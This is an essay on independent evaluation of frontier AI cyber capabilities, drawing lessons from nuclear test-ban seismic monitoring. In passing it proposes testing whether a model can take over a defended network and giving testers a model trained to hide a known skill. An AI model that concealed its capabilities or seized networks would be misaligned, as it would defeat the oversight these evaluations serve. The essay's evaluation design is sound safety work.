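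METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is a useful test of the company's safeguards. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redactions can evidently cover only a narrow kind of information and still remove most of what a reader needs to check a conclusion.

METR disclosed how extensive the redactions were, and its estimate of a doubled pace went beyond what Anthropic had said publicly. This is reasonable evidence that METR could report an unwelcome finding. It doesn't show what would happen after several such findings, because Anthropic could choose a different evaluator next time. A government or an independent foundation could reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators by choosing them and paying them for fixed terms.

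Running a model on a government computer also reduces the company's influence. When Los Alamos scientists use an OpenAI model on an isolated machine, they can choose their own tasks and withhold the results from the company. The dedicated computing that OpenAI has asked Congress to fund could let more agencies do the same. Agencies would still need the developer's help to get the best performance out of the model, especially soon after its release.

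### Secrecy

Developers cannot train a model on the questions in a classified benchmark, because they have never seen them. Earlier exposure to the answers may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a public test of exploit writing. Classified benchmarks can also use real vulnerabilities that would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders cannot tell whether a classified benchmark measures what matters, or whether officials have set the threshold sensibly.

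Early nuclear monitoring shows why outside checks are important. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismographs had detected the first fully contained underground explosion from no more than 400 kilometres away. After other scientists protested, the agency raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that this recording was also weak evidence, since it contained many similar signals from the same day. Outsiders could challenge the official figure because the agency did not control all the seismographs, but they could not challenge the results of a secret test of an unreleased model in the same way.

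The NSA, which has its own reasons to exploit weaknesses as well as repair them, also decides which models the June order covers. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) suggests that outsiders will have difficulty seeing how the agency decides.

The government could keep current tests secret and still allow more scrutiny. Scientists with clearance who don't work for the NSA could check the benchmarks and write a public summary of how well each one measures the intended skill. Agencies could also publish benchmarks they have replaced, along with the scores of the models they tested. If they waited two years, developers would gain almost nothing from training on the tests, but researchers could still check whether the scores had predicted anything.

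### National bias

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville counts four Eastern delegations and a single Western team at the 1958 conference, but describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. An international AI panel could similarly have members from thirty countries but far fewer independent points of view.

A government may distrust another country's research even when the researchers disagree with each other about policy. In 1959, the American physicists Hans Bethe, who supported a nuclear test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, presented the theory of muffled explosions together. Their agreement was good evidence that the physics was sound, and a 1966 test later confirmed the theory. But their agreement did not persuade the Soviet delegation, which suspected that the Americans wanted to delay a treaty.

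Current AI partnerships mostly connect the United States with its allies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and European Union institutions. It also describes a growing partnership with Britain on cyber defence, testing and evaluation. These governments can find one another's mistakes, but they have similar interests in judging Chinese AI to be strong or weak.

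Seismologists from rival states could work together partly because they practised mainly on natural earthquakes and did not have to share secrets. In the 1984 and 1991 trials, experimental data centres in or near Moscow, Washington, Stockholm and Canberra analysed the shared data. A centre that made a mistake or distorted its results could expect the others to notice.

Open-weight models could serve the same purpose in AI. American, Chinese and European teams could each download Kimi K3.1 Pro, run the same tests with the same computing budget and compare their scores. Nobody would have to hand over an unreleased model. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the results would still be relevant. To avoid helping one another's hackers, the teams could choose tasks such as reproducing published research or planning in a game with hidden traps.

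This would show whether the teams get the same answer when they test the same thing, but it would not reveal what a rival's secret models can do. It may also become possible to check the teams' results later. The Norwegian peace institute PRIO reports that after the Cold War, researchers compared the recordings of a large seismic array in Norway with American and Soviet nuclear test records, and found that the array had detected every test. AI testers should keep their full results so that similar comparisons can be made if developers someday open their records.

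### Access that developers can withdraw

The June order is "voluntary in form", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but it sets up substantial new government machinery. In a purely voluntary system, the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to stay out.

Developers may have less choice than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

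Informal pressure may produce more access but worse evidence. A company that doesn't know what result will get its model blocked has a reason to show the government as little as it can. It might stop running its most alarming tests, or give testers a model without explaining how to get its best performance. Clear legal duties would be fairer and more predictable, but they cannot force engineers to be helpful. A law could require a minimum, such as a month's access to each frontier model with its safeguards removed, and leave deeper research to agreements that last several years. Those agreements should require notice before either side withdraws, so that neither can abruptly end a study when its results become inconvenient.

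### A design for a joint programme

Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a frontier model can take over a network that people are actively defending, because AISI's hardest practice network had no defenders. The answer affects decisions such as whether a government should disconnect its most important systems from the internet.

The participants should agree on the question and the method before anyone sees a result. They might agree that success in fewer than one run in ten would leave current rules in place, while success in more than half would lead to disconnection. They should also decide which runs count. In 1959, Soviet scientists wanted to leave out recordings from stations at certain distances, and the two sides calculated magnitudes of 5.1 and 4.8 for the same explosion. A similar argument could arise over runs that crash or exceed their time limit. AISI, for example, counted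 only the completed runs of GPT-6 Astra.

The parties should do a small trial run with an older model before they finalise the agreement. The 1958 conference specified a seismograph that no country had yet built. When American scientists used the best instrument available, the Soviets rejected the new data because it didn't match the specification. AI testers could avoid a similar dispute by using the trial run to check that the network works and that the defenders can use their tools.

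Developers, security agencies, company defenders and outside scientists would then each record how often they expect the model to succeed and how the result would change their view. This applies the main lesson from adversarial collaboration, that a test narrows a disagreement most when the two sides expect different results.

At least two teams should run the test on the same model. If the model succeeded in nine of ten runs for one team and three of ten for the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The gap would probably come from differences in how the teams elicited the skill, so they should then compare their tools and instructions. Developers could also give both teams a model trained to hide a known skill and see whether they find it, which would be the closest equivalent to calibrating seismic instruments with an explosion of known size.

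Officials should take part, for example by directing the network's defence. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the problem was a "visceral belief gap", not a lack of information. An official who has spent a day losing control of a practice network may take the result more seriously than one who has only read the score. The experience is vivid but covers only one run, so the programme should also show officials the full results.

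Repeated rounds of forecasting would show whose judgement to trust. Suppose one group gives each of a series of events a 70 per cent chance and another gives each 40 per cent. If one group is right about the chances, about sixteen independent results would typically favour it by odds of roughly 20 to 1. At four questions every six months, collecting sixteen results would take two years. In practice it would take more results, because one unusually good model can affect several at once. Each round should therefore cover different skills, though a few tasks should stay the same from round to round so that the scores remain comparable.

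The programme could also begin with limited disclosure and expand it later. In the seismologists' first worldwide trial, countries exchanged basic measurements of each signal, such as its time and strength. In the second, they also exchanged full recordings. AI developers could first share scores and computing budgets, and later give approved scientists complete logs of what the model did.

Such work needs steady funding, but it would cost little by the industry's standards. The American panel that prompted Vela recommended spending about $18 million a year on better seismology, or roughly $200 million in today's money. Anthropic's estimated computing and infrastructure bill for one quarter of 2026 would fund fifty years of research on that scale. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* also noted that estimates of what the network could detect came from a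 small sample of tests. A programme that pays only for meetings will likewise have little test data on which to base its estimates.

The scientists should report what they measured and leave the decision to governments. Under the test ban treaty, for example, member states rather than technical staff judge whether someone has broken the rules. OpenAI similarly writes that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

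Scientists who still disagree after a round should publish their reasons in the same report as the majority. The 1959 talks produced separate Soviet, British and American statements, which recorded the positions but did little to resolve them. Dissents would be more useful if they included a numerical prediction that the next round could prove wrong. A scientist who thinks human defenders would stop the model might predict that it will succeed in fewer than two runs out of ten, and one who thinks defenders are too slow might predict more than seven. The next round, six months later, would prove at least one of these predictions wrong, and whoever made it would have to explain the result.
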